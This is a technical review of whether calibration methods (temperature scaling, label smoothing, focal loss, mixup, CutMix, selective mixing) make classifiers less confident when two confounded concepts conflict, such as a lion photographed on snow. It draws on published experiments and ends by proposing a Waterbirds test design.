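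The researchers then added random HANS training examples, which gave the model more cases where the shortcuts fail. If focal loss helped the model learn especially well from such cases, its advantage should have grown.

| $\gamma$ | HANS accuracy, none added | 100 added | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 52.2% | 60.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 60.7% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
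| 5 | 59.5% | 61.5% | 67.6% |

With 1,000 added examples, log loss did much better than any version of focal loss. This is likely because focal loss also reduces a conflict example's influence on training once the model gives its label a moderate probability, which may be too low to change the model's answer. Rajič and colleagues found that high values of $\gamma$ made predictions less certain without improving accuracy on difficult examples from the original test set.

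Early stopping may have put focal loss at a disadvantage. They stopped training when the loss on held-out data was lowest, which they suspect was too early for focal loss. Without early stopping or added examples, accuracy on HANS was nearly equal, at 64.8% with log loss and 65.2% with the best focal loss. These accuracies show which rule the model used, but they don't measure whether its confidence fell on conflict inputs.

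Choosing $\gamma$ is also hard without conflict examples. On ordinary MNLI test pairs, accuracy fell from 83.8% with log loss to 82.7% at $\gamma = 5$, so a developer who chose $\gamma$ by accuracy on such data would end up with log loss.

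## Does mixup make a model unsure between rival concepts?

Mixup trains a model on weighted averages of two examples. It averages the inputs, pixel by pixel for images, and gives the labels the same weights:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

If $x_i$ is a lion in the desert, $x_j$ is a husky on snow and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the blend looks like a double exposure with the lion and desert more visible. Its target is 70% "lion" and 30% "husky". Training draws new pairs and weights at every step, so the model rarely sees the same blend twice. The developer chooses a number $\alpha$ that sets how the weights are distributed. At $\alpha = 1$, every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while a smaller $\alpha$ keeps most blends close to one of the two originals.

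Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017 to improve accuracy. It might seem the most likely of the four methods to help with concept ambiguity, because it trains the model to split its probability between two classes when an input has features of both, such as a lion on snow.

### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that mixup could improve calibration as well as accuracy. For an 18-layer network, they reported these errors:

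| Training method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 8.9% | 6.6% |

At $\alpha = 1$ the error rose because the network became underconfident. When the researchers blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the nearer original, they did not get the same improvement in calibration, so the softened labels were an important part of the effect. Zhang, Deng and colleagues later proved in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models.

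Mixup also made a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on photographs from ten classes and measured how well its confidence separated photographs of those classes from other images. Mixup raised the AUROC from 81% to 83% for photographs of unseen classes and from 73% to 96% for random noise. Like the house numbers used to test focal loss, these images were unfamiliar inputs rather than conflict inputs.

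Mixup's benefit for calibration often disappears when the developer also uses temperature scaling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared mixup with ordinary training on four image datasets, using four sizes of network and three values of $\alpha$. Mixup gave a lower ECE in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling, but a higher one in nearly 82% of cases afterwards. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered the ECE from 3.99% to 2.22%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.79% with ordinary training and 1.07% with mixup. This difference is small in absolute terms, but a developer who plans to use temperature scaling has little reason to add mixup for calibration.

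Wang and colleagues explain the result by splitting mixup into two parts. One part pulls every input and label towards the average of the training set, and the other adds random variation that averages to zero. When the classes are equally common, pulling the labels towards their average is the same as label smoothing. Versions of mixup that used the original labels had much lower errors after temperature scaling than versions that kept the softened labels, but they lost mixup's advantage in accuracy.

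Mixup can also lower confidence too much when combined with other methods. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that the averaged predictions of several mixup-trained networks were underconfident, because averaging and mixup both lower confidence.

Other researchers blame the blends themselves. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that blends look too unlike real photographs for what the network learns about confidence from them to apply to real photographs. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, point out that the averaged label may not describe the blend accurately, so they instead train the network to be less confident about a blend than about an original. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, prove that the chance of a wrong label has a lower bound that rises with the distance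 between the two classes, and they blend dissimilar images less strongly. A lion in desert and a husky on snow are very dissimilar, so this method would produce fewer even blends of the two.

### Overlapping classes, where mixup can do better

When the same inputs can belong to more than one class, mixup can handle a kind of ambiguity that temperature scaling can't. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove this in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*.

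In their simplest example, each input is a point on a line, and the classes come in pairs. In one pair, the first class's points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the second's from $\alpha$ to $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a distance unrelated to mixup's own $\alpha$. The other pairs have the same layout but lie far away. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the two classes overlap between 0.5 and 1, where both labels are equally likely. A well-calibrated model should give each of the two classes 50% in the overlap and every other class 0%.

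Suppose a model fits all its training labels with high confidence and its outputs change little close to each training point. A new point in the overlap between two classes will often lie next to a training point, and the model gives it that point's label with near certainty. About half of these labels are wrong. Raising the temperature lowers the model's confidence, but it spreads the probability over all the remaining classes, because the logit for the other class in the pair is no higher than the logits for unrelated classes. With 1,000 classes, a very high temperature gives each class 0.1%, when the two classes in the pair should get about 50% each.

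Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are the true ones. For $k$ classes, they prove that the error after temperature scaling is at least of the order of

$$\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{k}\right)\ln k$$

even if the developer knows the true probabilities and uses them to choose the temperature. This grows with the number of classes as fast as the error of a uniform guess. With a modified form of mixup, the error stays below a constant that depends on neither the overlap nor the number of classes. Blends of nearby points from the two classes cover the overlap, and their labels teach the model to give both classes some probability there.

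The theorem only describes what happens as the number of classes becomes large, and the modified mixup blends $d + 1$ nearby points at a time in $d$ dimensions. Chidambaram and Ge only conjecture that blending two points is enough for real networks.

They also tested ordinary mixup on image datasets with artificial overlaps. They paired each class with another and changed a share of its training labels to the other class's label. On CIFAR-10, the average log loss on test images was as follows:

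| Training labels changed | Ordinary training with temperature scaling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 3.21 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 |

However, the experiment exaggerates the weakness of temperature scaling. A very high temperature would give all ten classes equal probability and a log loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The losses were 3.21 and 5.95, so the temperatures in those runs were much too low for the test images. A better temperature would have narrowed the gap, though we can't tell by how much. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the best possible temperature.

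In all these cases, similar training inputs in the overlap sometimes have one label and sometimes the other, so a method that averages over neighbouring examples can detect the disagreement. Confounded concepts produce no such disagreement, because they give the same label to every training photograph. The theorem is also about average error on inputs from the training distribution. A lion on snow has zero probability under that distribution, so a model could give it any confidence without changing the average error.

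### Blending a lion in desert with a husky on snow

In the two-feature example, the only training inputs are $(1, 3)$ for a lion in desert and $(-1, -3)$ for a husky on snow. A blend with weight $\lambda$ on the lion is

$$\lambda\,(1, 3) + (1-\lambda)\,(-1, -3) = (2\lambda - 1)\,(1, 3)$$

so every blend lies on the line through $(1, 3)$. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the blend is $(0.8, 2.4)$, a slightly faint lion in a slightly faint desert, with a target of 90% "lion". The animal and the background always fade together. No weight produces $(1, -3)$, the lion on snow.

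The mixed labels therefore can't determine which concept is right. A model that uses only the animal and a model that uses only the background can both fit every mixed label exactly. Given a photograph of a lion on snow, the first is 100% confident that it shows a lion, and the second is 100% confident that it shows a husky.

A linear model trained by gradient descent falls between these two, because it weights the features in proportion to $(1, 3)$. Such a model responds only to an input's position along the line. The point on the line closest to a lion on snow is $-0.8 \times (1, 3)$, a blend of 10% lion and 90% husky. If the model fits the mixed labels exactly, it therefore classifies a lion on snow as a husky with 90% confidence.

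A linear model with a logistic output can't fit the mixed labels exactly, because the labels change in a straight line from one class to the other and the logistic function is curved. With random pairs and $\alpha = 1$, the model's loss is lowest when the agreement logit is about 3.5.

| Photograph | Answer | Exact fit to the mixed labels | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | lion | 100% | 97% |
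| Lion on snow | husky | 90% | 94% |
| Lion in faint desert | lion | 85% | 92% |

With an exact fit, mixup produces a 10-point gap between the lion in desert and the lion on snow, compared with less than 4 points for temperature scaling when it set agreement confidence to 95%. Mixup softens predictions unevenly, leaving a typical training photograph at full confidence and lowering confidence for inputs nearer the middle of the line. But the lion in faint desert still ranks below the lion on snow, as it did with the other three methods.

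The drop depends on how close in strength the two features are. If the background is $k$ times as strong as the animal, the exact-fit confidence on a conflict input is $k^2/(k^2+1)$. An ordinary lion in desert gets lower confidence than the lion on snow if the desert feature is weak enough. The last column gives this threshold as a share of the desert feature's usual strength.

| Background strength $k$ | Confidence on a conflict input | Desert strength needed to rank above it |
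|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | any |
| 1.5 | 69% | 11% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% |

When the features are nearly equal, mixup makes the conflict easy to see. At a strength of 1.5, confidence is 69%, well below the 85% that an ordinary linear model gives when its agreement confidence is 99%. Mixup widens the differences in confidence but doesn't change the ranking in the last column, which depends only on positions along the line.

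A deep network can respond to more than an input's position along this line, and no mixed label constrains its output elsewhere. Thulasidasan and colleagues note that all blends lie within the convex hull of the training data, the region made up of weighted averages of training examples. They tested confidence outside this region by adding increasing amounts of a random pattern to photographs. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, while an ordinary network's fell and then rose again. This test also used unfamiliar inputs, not conflict inputs.

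### When the features vary in strength

Blending can produce faint conflict inputs if the training photographs vary. In the earlier example, the lions were $(1, 2)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 4)$, and the huskies were their mirror images. Blending 40% of the lion $(1, 4)$ with 60% of the husky $(-1, -2)$ gives $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which is slightly more husky than lion but slightly more desert than snow. Blending still can't produce a clear lion on snow, because a blend has a full-strength lion only if both originals are lions, and every lion has desert behind it.

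This faint conflict input is labeled 40% "lion", which exactly matches the strength of the animal in it. The label always matches the animal's strength, because only the animal is equally strong in every lion photograph. Mixup therefore leads a linear model to ignore the background here, as label smoothing did, and the model's confidence again does not reflect the conflict.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), who also study label smoothing, prove that mixup has this preference for steady features in linear models, for any symmetric distribution of mixing weights that blends examples. They also ran experiments with a telltale pixel and with faint coloured backgrounds, where the steady feature was the wrong one to rely on. Mixup had a high test error in these experiments at every $\alpha$ they tried, up to 8.

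Other kinds of variation lead mixup to use both concepts. In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied data in which each class has two features and one is strong when the other is weak. Photographs taken from different distances might be like this, since a close-up of a lion shows little desert. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network can learn only one of the features for almost all classes, while mixup that averages two examples equally learns both for every class. When the two examples come from different classes, the model should give each class 50%, however strong the features are in the originals. It can do this by giving the two features equal weight, because their strengths always add up to the same total.

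A network that gives both features equal weight could signal a conflict between them. Suppose the lions are $(0.1, 0.9)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the huskies are their mirror images. With equal weights, every lion gets the same logit, while a lion on snow at $(0.5, -0.5)$ gets a logit of zero, which means 50% confidence. A strong lion on faint snow, at $(0.9, -0.1)$, gets only 80% of the usual logit. A threshold could therefore separate the conflicting images from the ordinary ones. In this linear version, however, ordinary training would also find equal weights, so the signal comes from the variation in the data, not from mixup. Mixup's proven advantage is for a nonlinear network with many classes.

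Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on images by attaching to each training image a second one from another class, always the same class for a given label. They made one image brighter as the other became fainter. In the test images, they left the second image's half blank. On CIFAR-10, the error was 27.8% with ordinary training, 22.3% with equal-weight mixup and 18.5% with mixup at $\alpha = 1$, so the mixup networks had learned more about the original images. But the test removed one feature and never made the two conflict, so it did not measure how confident the networks would be if they did.

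*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) reports that ordinary training hardly learns features that occur in only a few examples, and that mixup helps a network learn them through the common features. Confounded concepts are a different problem because both occur in every training example.

### CutMix can put an animal on the wrong background

Mixup blends whole photographs, so it can't separate an animal from its background, but cutting and pasting can. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) replaced a random rectangle of one training image with the same part of another and weighted the labels by area. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 21.4% with CutMix, 22.6% with mixup and 23.7% with neither.

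Suppose both animals stand in the middle of their photographs, and the rectangle is half as wide and half as high as the image. A rectangle from the lion photograph can then replace the husky with a lion and leave the snow around it. The result is a conflict input, even though the concepts agree in both original photographs. The rectangle covers a quarter of the image, so the target is 25% "lion" and 75% "husky".

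CutMix could therefore lower confidence on conflict inputs, and the argument about averages does not rule this out. But the target depends on the size of the patch, not on doubt between the two concepts. A larger patch showing the same lion would raise the target for "lion". If the patch falls in a corner, it may add snow but no husky to a picture of a lion in the desert, and the target still becomes partly "husky".

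Labels based on area may even favour the background concept. In both pictures, a model that measures how much of the background is snow comes close to the target, while a model that responds only to the animal does not. In a real photograph of a lion on snow, all the background is snow, so the first model would confidently predict "husky". Yun and colleagues found some evidence against this. CutMix raised the network's accuracy at locating objects on ImageNet by 1.0 percentage point, whereas mixup lowered it by 0.5. Better location suggests more attention to the animal, but these tests don't measure which feature the network uses when the animal and background conflict.

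CutMix adds two assumptions to the training data: that parts of different images can be combined sensibly, and that labels should be mixed in proportion to the area each image covers. The first makes new combinations possible. The second is a convenient rule that doesn't depend on what the developer wanted the labels to mean.

### Selective mixing needs examples of the conflict

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang et al., 2022) proposed LISA, which uses domain labels to choose which pairs to blend. Here, the domain labels would record the background of each photograph. Sometimes LISA blends two examples with the same class but different domains, such as a lion in desert and a lion on snow. In the two-feature example, an equal blend of these is $(1, 0)$, a lion with no net background, and its label is still "lion". At other times it blends examples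 from the same domain but different classes, such as a lion on snow and a husky on snow. The background then stays the same while the label changes, so the model can't use the background to predict the label.

The researchers tested LISA on datasets in which most examples fit a shortcut but some contradict it. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, the model classifies portraits as men or women, and hair colour is the shortcut. CivilComments contains toxic and harmless online comments that mention various groups of people. The table gives accuracy on the combination of class and domain where the model does worst. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations.

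| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Mixup | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Mixup and reweighting | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Plain mixup did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. LISA did best on all three, but reweighting alone achieved most of the improvement. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad investigated why in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023). Choosing pairs changes how often each kind of example appears in training, so they trained on the same selected pairs without blending them. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup was no better than the best way of resampling the original images, and they attribute its whole benefit there to the change in frequencies. Blending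 did help in some other cases, such as a set of yearbook portraits, where mixing only within the same class improved accuracy without changing the class frequencies.

Resampling and LISA both need some conflict examples. If every lion stands in desert and every husky on snow, LISA has no valid pairs to blend, because no two lions come from different domains and no lion shares a domain with a husky. Yao and colleagues sometimes dropped the domain labels and mixed any two examples of the same class, but with these photographs that would only blend lions in desert with each other.

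If the developer has a few lions on snow with the label "lion", the data already favour the animal concept. LISA can then help the model learn it, and high confidence on other lions on snow would be correct. Domain labels are useful even without such photographs, because a developer who records the background of every training image can see that two of the four combinations are missing before training any model.

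## What do experiments show about calibrated confidence and mistakes?

A classifier that has learned the unintended concept gets conflict inputs wrong. If calibration lowered confidence mainly on wrong predictions, it would help catch inputs like the lion on snow, at least for that classifier. Researchers have tested how well calibrated confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, but mostly on test images that were not chosen to make two concepts conflict.

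### Right and wrong predictions on ordinary images

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary log loss, mixup, label smoothing or focal loss. They ran each combination three times and measured AUROC on test images. AUROC here is the chance that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

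| Data and network | Ordinary | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
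| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.6% |

Ordinary training has the highest average AUROC in every row, although the other methods improved calibration. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup cut the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% and focal loss cut it to 1.60%. But mixup lowered that network's AUROC by almost four percentage points and label smoothing lowered it by nine, while focal loss left it about the same. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, and some of mixup's were within the variation between runs. An 18-layer network on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

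The researchers also set aside 10% of the training images to fit a temperature, and temperature scaling made failure prediction slightly worse. Even when they chose the temperature on the test images, which gives the method an unfair advantage, the improvement was negligible. These datasets have 10 and 100 classes, so a temperature could have changed how the predictions ranked by confidence, but any changes did little to separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

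AUROC averages over all thresholds, and the results look different at a lenient one. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of a network's correct predictions on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 with ordinary training also accepted 45.0% of its mistakes, compared with 41.2% with mixup and 44.8% with label smoothing. Mixup was slightly better than ordinary training by this measure for all four networks on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing did about as well as ordinary training here despite its much lower AUROC, so it must do worse at stricter thresholds, where a user keeps only the most confident predictions. This fits the earlier finding that smoothing suppresses correct predictions most.

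### Why better calibration need not separate mistakes

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by pointing out that calibration and failure prediction reward different things. Suppose two classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 photographs right:

| Classifier | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 99% | 70% | 7.9% | 100% |

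Classifier A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 100 mistakes. Classifier B is badly calibrated because all its predictions with 70% confidence are wrong, but flagging predictions below 80% confidence would catch every mistake. A calibration method that turned B into A would reduce the ECE to zero but remove all the information that helps find mistakes.

The experiments showed a similar but much milder effect. Mixup and label smoothing lowered the networks' confidence in their right predictions, so the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped more. As evidence, the researchers report that the ECE got worse when they calculated it on right predictions alone. This is weak evidence by itself, because accuracy on right predictions is always 100% and any drop in confidence therefore raises the ECE. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that the two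 groups became harder to separate.

Calibration and separation can improve together. The same researchers combined two training methods that favor flat minima, where the network's weights can change slightly without raising the loss much. One method averages the weights from several points in training, and the other trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. It also improved failure prediction on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. The researchers suggest that flat minima make a network rely less on misleading features, but they did not test this with conflict inputs.

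In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to methods for detecting images from classes absent from training. They found that many of these methods also harm failure prediction, because they lower confidence on familiar images that the network classifies correctly. If a network was trained on huskies but not giraffes, a score designed to reject giraffes may therefore be worse than ordinary confidence at catching a misclassified husky. This is a reason to test any proposed signal of concept ambiguity directly on conflict inputs, since success with one kind of doubtful input may not carry over to another.

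### Do the comparisons depend on the measure?

Comparing AUROCs between networks can mislead when each network makes different mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that a training method that adds easily detected mistakes may raise the AUROC while making the classifier worse. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better, and a method can lower it by preventing mistakes or by detecting them.

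For example, their own benchmark compared ConfidNet with a method that averages predictions made with random units switched off. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier gives to the true class. It had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100, but the averaging method also made the classifier more accurate. The averaging method's AURC was 0.0670, compared with 0.0727 for ConfidNet, so it let fewer mistakes through overall.

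The same issue affects some of Zhu and colleagues' mixup results. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, mixup slightly worsened the AUROC but improved the AURC from 0.0520 to 0.0505. The published figures imply an error rate of about 19% with mixup and 20% without it, which would explain the better AURC. A user who only wants fewer undetected mistakes might reasonably choose mixup here.

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing made a ResNet-110's mistakes harder to detect. It raised the AURC from 0.0099 to 0.0245, although the error rates with and without smoothing were nearly equal.

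Jaeger and colleagues tested many confidence scores on six image datasets, with shifts such as corrupted images and new subtypes of a known class. No specialised score consistently beat simple softmax confidence across these conditions. They regard calibration as separate from ranking predictions, and their benchmark does not compare temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup.

Temperature scaling can improve ranking in one practical way, by reducing ties caused by rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a confidence extremely close to 100% is rounded to exactly 100%. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happens once the top logit is about 17 above the others. Two predictions with logit gaps of 20 and 30 then tie, although their logits still rank them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, about 82% of confidences rounded to 100% at 32-bit precision, and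 the AUROC for failure prediction was 85.9%. At 64-bit precision, it was 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before softmax has a similar benefit because it shrinks the gaps, but it only recovers an order already present in the logits.

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, replied to the claim that calibration harms failure prediction. They ranked a ResNet-50's predictions on Tiny-ImageNet by entropy and removed the most uncertain ones first. Temperature scaling gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than no calibration. Accuracy was higher still with their own method, which adjusts the temperature for each class according to whether the model is overconfident or underconfident about that class.

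Label smoothing had the highest accuracy on the full test set, but fell behind once 5% of the images were removed. A version of focal loss caught up with temperature scaling when 20% were removed, then fell behind again. The reply's results support temperature scaling and match the earlier finding about label smoothing.

The disagreement over temperature scaling is probably smaller than it sounds. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so a temperature can change the order of predictions more, and entropy depends on all 200 probabilities. The result also comes from a single network. It shows that suitable calibration can help find mistakes in some settings, but it isn't evidence about conflict inputs, because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

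### Causal judgments by language models

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight language models on direct causation, which is easy to confuse with indirect causation. They asked the models whether one variable directly causes another and checked the answers against six published causal graphs. In a simple graph, exposure to a virus causes infection, which causes a positive test. Exposure causes the positive test only indirectly, so the right answer for that pair is "no".

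A model that answers "yes" whenever two variables are causally related will be right about direct links but wrong about indirect links and reversed ones, such as whether infection causes exposure. The indirect and reversed pairs are conflict inputs, because the variables are causally related but the first doesn't directly cause the second. This case is only loosely comparable to the lions and huskies, because the question tells the model which concept to use and nobody knows exactly what the model's training data contained.

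The models answered "yes" to 40.0% of indirect pairs and 36.0% of reversed pairs, but to only 28.2% of other pairs without a direct link. They also gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Among the wrong "yes" answers, confidence was at least 80 for 80.8% of those on indirect pairs, 84.6% of those on reversed pairs and 78.4% of those on the other pairs. Mistakes on indirect and reversed pairs were therefore at least as likely to come with high confidence as mistakes on the other pairs. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, since experts can disagree about which links belong in a graph.

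To test temperature scaling, the researchers saved the logits for "yes" and "no" from two models and divided them by different temperatures. Higher temperatures lowered the calibration error of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The calibration of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 changed less. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones stayed nearly the same for both models. With only two possible answers, temperature should not change it except through rounding.

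There was little useful ranking to preserve. Across the five larger models, confidence calculated from the logits had an average AUROC of 58%, and it was often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 45%. The share of five differently worded prompts that produced the same answer had an AUROC of 77%, although the differences between methods were not statistically significant across the six graphs.

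### One model's confidence when a shortcut fails

Datasets with a known shortcut are a closer match for the lion and husky problem. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five such datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They grouped the test examples by label and shortcut feature, such as water birds on land. They then discarded predictions below a confidence threshold and measured each group's accuracy as they raised it. If a classifier were less confident about its mistakes, accuracy would rise with the threshold.

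This worked on average but often failed for the group where the classifier was least accurate:

| Dataset | Task and shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour, from gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | bird type, from background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung, from support devices | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic comments, from mentions of Christianity | mixed |
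| MultiNLI | relation between sentences, from negation words | rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, rejecting half of all predictions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the more confident the classifier was about an image in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

The two-feature example can produce the same effect. With weights of $c(1, 3)$ and $c = 0.3$, the classifier labels a clear lion on snow at $(1, -3)$ a "husky" with 92% confidence. If the snow is much fainter, at $(1, -0.2)$, the logit is $0.4c$ and the classifier correctly labels the photograph "lion", but with only 53% confidence. A confidence threshold of 60% would reject the right answer and keep the wrong one. When a classifier relies mostly on the shortcut, it gets a conflict input right only if the shortcut is weak in that input, and its confidence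 is then low.

Jones and colleagues also compared each confidence threshold with a rule that accepted the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picked them at random, regardless of group. The worst group did better under the random rule. When the researchers instead trained classifiers to perform about equally well on every group, thresholds improved accuracy in every group. That training needs both group labels and examples in which the shortcut fails.

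These results show that conflict inputs can produce many confident mistakes, but they don't include the AUROC for distinguishing conflict inputs from agreement inputs. A group's mistakes could be highly confident even if its average confidence were somewhat lower than that of other groups.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify CelebA faces as old or young. The training set had extra old men and young women, which made gender a strong shortcut for predicting age. Old women and young men, the conflict inputs, made up 33% of the dataset. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on labelled validation images to predict the network's mistakes from general image features. Of the images it flagged as likely mistakes, 89% were old women or young men. The network's own confidence identified these groups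 less consistently.

The gap suggests that the images contained information about the conflict that the network's confidence did not fully reflect. But the mistake detector had the important advantage of learning from a validation set with equal numbers of all four combinations of age and gender, including many labelled conflict inputs. A developer without such examples couldn't build it.

Chest X-rays are an example from outside standard photograph collections. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a medical image model to detect a collapsed lung. The shortcut is a chest drain, as in the pneumothorax classifier described earlier. The conflict inputs are X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, and of healthy lungs or lungs with another disease where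 a drain is present.

The researchers measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 50%. In the later layers, the average was between 35 and 41 percentage points for patients with a collapsed lung, with or without a drain. For patients without a collapsed lung, it was below 25 points, but it was higher for those with a drain (the conflict inputs) than for those without one (the agreement inputs). The model was overconfident with and without drains, and its calibration was only slightly better on images with drains.

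The confidence figures are suggestive at best, because this model may not have relied heavily on drains and the drain labels were unreliable. The model's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 84.0% on images with drains and 81.2% on images without them, whereas an earlier network that Pedersen and colleagues cite scored 94.0% and 77.0%. A computer program had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers inspected five images, three labelled as having no drain did have one.

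Good calibration on ordinary data doesn't rule out a shortcut in language models either. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) reports that language models that appear well calibrated often rely more on shortcuts. We would expect this if a shortcut works almost perfectly on the calibration data, as the background does for lions and huskies.

Some evidence, however, suggests that uncertainty can help somewhat in finding conflict inputs when the model has already seen a few of them in training. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a method that looks for groups of examples about which a model is uncertain, then retrains the model to do better where the shortcut fails. Its tests include Waterbirds and CelebA.

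### Why these datasets are not pure tests

In the Waterbirds and CelebA training data, the concepts that could explain the labels sometimes disagree. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) gives the number of examples of each combination in both datasets. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 240 (5%) show a bird on the "wrong" background. An ideal learner could use those images to work out that the label refers to the bird.

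CelebA is even further from complete confounding. Its training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, so nearly all the blond people in it are women. But it also has 71,629 women who are not blond, so the rule "women are blond and men are not" would be wrong on about 45% of the training images. Mistakes on blond men are a problem of rare examples and shortcuts, but the training data do not fit the concepts "blond" and "woman" equally well.

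Calibrating on the standard validation sets is also a problem. Half of the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images, for example, are conflict inputs, so a developer who fits a temperature or chooses a smoothing level on them uses information that a fully confounded dataset would not provide.

A brief literature search found no study that compares temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup on conflict inputs after training on fully confounded concepts. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) may have the closest design. It calibrates classifiers on held-out data from the training source, then tests them on separate groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. A decisive experiment could adapt this design by removing every conflict input before training and calibration.

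### An experiment that would settle the question

Waterbirds is convenient because its creators pasted birds onto backgrounds. Agreement and conflict images are both composites, so a network can't tell them apart just by noticing that someone has edited the picture. The experimenter would divide the data like this:

| Bird and background | Original training images | Images kept for training | Images kept for calibration | Test images |
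|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 0 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 0 | 0 | 642 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

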